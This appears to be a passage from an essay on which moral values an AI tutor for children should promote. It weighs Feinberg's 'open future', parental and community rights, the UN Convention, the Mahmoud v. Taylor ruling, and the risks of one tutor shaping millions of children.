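In a 1980 essay, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". According to *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), he divided children's special rights into those that meet present needs, such as food and shelter, and "rights-in-trust", which adults must protect until the child is old enough to use them. A baby can't yet walk, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her right to walk later. Feinberg thought adults could also violate a child's right to choose her own way of life before she was able to choose. He compared the adult's role to that of a trustee who looks after property until its owner grows up.

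A tutor built on this idea would teach children about ways of life other than their parents', give reasons for its claims and avoid pressing children towards commitments that are hard to undo. It would also have to avoid making children too reliant on it. If a girl asked it what to do in every quarrel and it always told her, she might reach adulthood with many options but little practice choosing between them, even if all its advice had been good.

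One difficulty with this idea is that adults can't keep every option open. Parents who want their daughter to become a concert violinist must start her early, and she can't spend those practice hours on gymnastics. A child who has learned to compare religions may never be able to hold one as unquestioningly as her grandparents do. Part of Feinberg's answer was to follow the child's own nature and strengthen the tendencies she already has. That helps with music or sport, but a young child's moral tendencies depend partly on how people have treated her, and may soon depend on an AI tutor too.

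Defenders can drop the demand that a child have as many options as possible and ask only that she keep a reasonable range and the ability to change her mind. This version is more convincing. It also allows a good deal of moral teaching, because a girl who learns not to cheat can still become a nun, a soldier or a violinist. But it is more useful for ruling out methods, such as manipulation and concealment, than for deciding which values a tutor should promote.

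### Families and communities

Parents usually know their child better than any company does, love her, and live with the results of her upbringing. Parents in different families also disagree about values, and many people think a free society should let them. If parents chose the values their child's tutor taught, a Quaker child could hear about pacifism while a soldier's daughter heard about duty and courage. One teacher could hardly manage this with 25 pupils, but a company can give each child's tutor different instructions.

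Peter Vallentyne argues in *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) that people hold parental rights only if this is in the child's best interests, and so have significantly fewer such rights than most people assume. Some parents would use a tutor's settings to teach contempt for their neighbours, and others might stop the tutor from telling a frightened child where to get help. A defender of family choice can accept firm limits in such cases and still let parents decide about diet, worship, manners and much else.

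Leaving the decision to "families or communities" also doesn't settle whose choice prevails when they disagree. A local school board can represent its community and still choose lessons that some families can't accept. Religious or ethnic minorities have the most to lose if the community decides. Letting families decide instead is riskiest for children who disagree with their parents.

### What the law says about children and parents

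The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives some weight to both children and parents. Governments adopted it in 1989, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes that most countries have ratified it, though the United States has not. Article 14 protects the child's freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and also her parents' right to guide her in a way that suits her developing abilities. Article 12 gives children who can form their own views the right to express them on matters that affect them, and requires adults to give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity.

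The Convention also promotes particular values. Its aims for education, listed in Article 29, include respect for human rights, for the child's parents and culture, for other civilisations and for the natural environment, as well as tolerance and equality of the sexes. A tutor that followed it would have to respect a family's traditions while teaching some things that some families reject.

UNICEF Innocenti's *Guidance on AI and Children* (2025) draws ten requirements for governments and companies from the Convention, including safety, privacy, non-discrimination, transparency, inclusion, and the child's best interests and wellbeing. These requirements mainly concern how companies and their systems should treat children, rather than which virtues children should acquire. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* goes a little further: it treats safety as a minimum and calls for systems that actively support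 children's development and dignity. Neither document is binding, and neither defines good moral development.

American law gives parents a more specific power. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, objected on religious grounds to storybooks with lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender characters in elementary English lessons. The school board had let parents withdraw their children from these lessons, then stopped. On 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the parents were entitled to a temporary order letting them opt their children out while the case continued (Bomboy, 2025, *Supreme Court rules parents can opt out children from LGBTQ storybooks*).

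The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* relied heavily on *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 case about Amish parents who refused to send their children to high school. The test is whether a school's policy poses "a very real threat of undermining" the religious beliefs and practices that parents want to pass on. The majority objected that the books presented certain values as worth celebrating and pressured children to conform, according to a passage of the opinion quoted by National Review. The judges thought the problem was worse because authority figures would present the books to young children.

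Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that merely being exposed to beliefs contrary to one's own does not violate religious freedom, and she predicted "chaos" in public schools, according to Religion News Service. The legal scholar Asma Uddin, in *When inclusion becomes compulsion*, sees the decision more favourably, as protecting a pluralist society when the state gives young children moral instruction. But Katskee and Lupu (2026), in *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, studied Montgomery County's new opt-out rules and concluded that education for life in a pluralistic democracy will suffer.

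The Maryland case ended in February 2026 with a judgment, agreed to by both sides, that requires the county to allow opt-outs from instruction involving certain books (summarized in ReligiousLiberty.TV, 2026). By then, a Massachusetts court had applied the Supreme Court's ruling to the case of a five-year-old whose Christian father objected to ten books. The court ordered the school to make reasonable efforts to keep the books' content from the boy in the classroom "or any other school setting" (quoted in Religion Clause, *Lower Court Applies Supreme Court's Classroom Religious Opt-Out Decision*, 2025).

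No court seems to have applied *Mahmoud* to an AI tutor. Its reasoning could apply to a tutor that a public school requires young children to use, especially if the tutor presses a moral view on them. The California Department of Education advises schools that they must notify parents about material that meets the court's test and let them opt out, though it also urges caution in applying the ruling. Schools would find it harder to give notice about a tutor than about a set of storybooks, because nobody can list everything a tutor might say. A school could instead describe the moral subjects the tutor will discuss and turn some of them off for particular children, though a child might still raise those subjects herself.

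The ruling covers only religious objections, so a secular parent with equally strong views can't rely on it. It applies to public schools, not to a company that sells a tutor directly to families. It would probably affect a school that followed Hand's advice on homosexuality, since he wants teachers to persuade pupils that a standard many religious parents hold is unjustified.

### Leaving moral formation to people

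William Bennett was US education secretary in the 1980s and an early advocate of character education, and Jon Hage founded a company that runs charter schools. In *AI can mimic a teacher, but it cannot shepherd a soul*, Bennett and Hage (2026) accept that AI can help a struggling pupil at midnight. But they argue that it can't love her, recognise when she needs encouragement more than information, or show integrity by doing right when nobody is watching. They call AI "inherently amoral" and don't want children to use it unsupervised. They mainly fear that pupils without a firm grounding in judgement and character won't be able to tell whether AI's answers are honest or right.

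The article is a short opinion piece and some of its claims go too far. It describes AI models as lying and cheating "by design", although developers train them not to. It also doesn't show that a system must be able to love a child to teach her anything about morality, since books can teach her about morality without being able to love her.

A more developed version starts from Aristotle's view that moral virtues, unlike intellectual ones, come mainly from practice rather than teaching. An Encyclopedia.pub entry applies this distinction to what AI can add to education, and it does not treat AI as wholly opposed to forming virtue. On this view, a tutor could help the girl understand why copying deceives her teacher, but she would have to become honest by dealing honestly with people. The Jubilee Centre makes the same point about civic virtues such as cooperation and civility, which children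 develop by working and disagreeing with one another.

The Daily Signal's *The Friction Our Children Need in the Age of AI*, another opinion article, adds that a chatbot can't bear responsibility for a child. This may be the best argument for leaving moral formation to people, because it would still hold if chatbots became much wiser. A mother who gives her daughter bad advice has to face her afterwards, and can apologise and try to make amends. The company behind a chatbot may have to pay damages, but nobody there knows the girl or has to live with how she turns out. A Religion News Service article makes a religious argument, that moral judgement is a gift to human beings, who are made in God's image. That may persuade Christian families, but a school that serves everyone needs a reason that others can accept too.

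However, some children have no adult they can safely ask. The German mentoring trial suggests that the children who gain most from another moral influence may be those who get least of it at home. One could argue that these children need a mentor rather than a chatbot. That is a good reason to pay for more mentors, but even the German organisers could not find enough.

The company would still have to tell its tutor how to respond when a child confesses to something. The most consistent instruction would be to answer honestly and briefly, without trying to form the child's character, and to encourage her to talk to someone she trusts. If she is in danger, the tutor should do more.

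### A child asks whether eating meat is wrong

Suppose an eight-year-old learns where sausages come from and asks her tutor whether it is wrong to eat meat. Many thoughtful people disagree about the answer. Jains avoid meat because they reject violence towards living things, while Judaism and Islam permit eating meat but have rules about which animals people may eat and how to slaughter them. The child probably hasn't formed a firm view, so the tutor's answer could matter more than its opinion on hitting or lying. The table shows what each approach would require the tutor to do.

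| Approach | What the tutor would do | Where it runs into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Shared virtues | Talk about kindness to animals, self-control and gratitude for food | Traditions that all praise kindness disagree about whether it rules out meat |
| Decisively justified standards | Explain the main arguments on both sides without recommending either | Somebody must first decide that the arguments are inconclusive |
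| An open future | Give her accurate facts, show her that people live well either way, and leave her free to change her mind | She has to eat something tonight, and habits begin before she can choose |
| Family or community values | Explain what her family believes and why | She may already disagree with them |
| Moral formation by people | Answer factual questions and suggest that she talk to her parents | Choosing which facts to mention can already steer her |

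Hand treats the morality of eating meat as an open question, but not every philosopher would. Peter Singer has argued since the 1970s that the suffering of farm animals counts as much as similar human suffering, and that most meat production is therefore indefensible. Someone convinced by that argument would want the tutor to teach its conclusion as directly as the rule against cheating. Hand's theory may also make the question look more open than it is. Because the theory is based on mutual benefit, and pigs can't make agreements with us or threaten us, it protects them only as far as people sympathise with them. Clayton and Stevens make this complaint about future generations, and it applies at least as well to animals.

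Despite these differences, the same first reply could satisfy people from all five camps. The tutor could say that animals such as pigs and cows can feel pain, and that some people think it is wrong to kill them for food while others think it is all right if farmers treat them well. It could add that families and religions have different rules, ask what made her wonder, and suggest that she also ask her parents. It should not tell her that animals feel nothing, even if her parents would prefer that, because this would be dishonest. It also should not describe a slaughterhouse in detail to shock her into agreement.

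If she asks, "But what do you think?", people would again disagree about how the tutor should answer. Hand would want the tutor to avoid pushing her either way. Her parents might want it to support the family's view, and Singer's followers might want it to say that factory farming is wrong. The tutor could say that it would rather help her think than decide for her. It should be careful about claiming to have no leaning, since tests have found that models lean towards some moral and political views.

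### When one choice reaches millions of children

A teacher with strong views on meat might influence a class of 25. El Salvador's planned tutor is meant for more than a million pupils, so if its answers changed the views of one pupil in a hundred, that would be more than 10,000 children. In an opinion article for Fox News, Kent Ingle objects to letting "unelected tech companies" with their own worldviews and commercial interests decide which values education emphasises. Private publishers have long influenced schools too, but an AI tutor, unlike a textbook, can advise a child about her quarrel with a friend.

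A single tutor also removes the chance for teachers to correct one another's mistakes. Suppose a child has six teachers during primary school, and each has a one-in-five chance of giving her bad advice on some question. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that all six would mislead her would be about one in 16,000 (0.2⁶). With one tutor throughout, the chance could stay at one in five, and every other child with that tutor would get the same bad advice. The real difference would be smaller, because teachers share training and prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent, and because a tutor's answers vary with the wording of a question, but it would still be large.

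Some of those mistakes will be ones that hardly anyone recognises yet. A tutor built on respectable American opinion in 1955 would probably have taught children that homosexuality was shameful. People changed their minds partly because a minority kept arguing, at home and in public, for a view that most others rejected. If most children grew up with a tutor that presented the majority view as settled, such minorities could find it harder to get a hearing. Even people who accept Hand's theory therefore have a reason to keep the list of settled standards short and open to challenge.

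Having one tutor teach many children has some advantages. Nobody can observe every teacher in a country, but outsiders could put the same thousand moral questions to a tutor and publish the answers. The company could then correct a bad answer everywhere in a day, though it could also introduce one just as fast. Letting families adjust the tutor would make it less uniform, but children in the same class might then hear such different accounts of right and wrong that they got less practice at living with disagreement. Katskee and Lupu fear something similar from opt-outs.

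A company should therefore need a stronger justification the more children it reaches and the harder its product is to avoid. A family can stop using an app, but a pupil can't easily refuse a tutor her ministry has chosen. It is easy to defend giving such a tutor strict rules of honest conduct and having it discourage cheating, which schools already forbid. It is harder to defend giving it a view on eating meat. Parents can discuss that subject with their child, and her own opinion should count for more as she gets older. Teachers can also have their classes discuss what the tutor says, as the teacher in Sapporo did.
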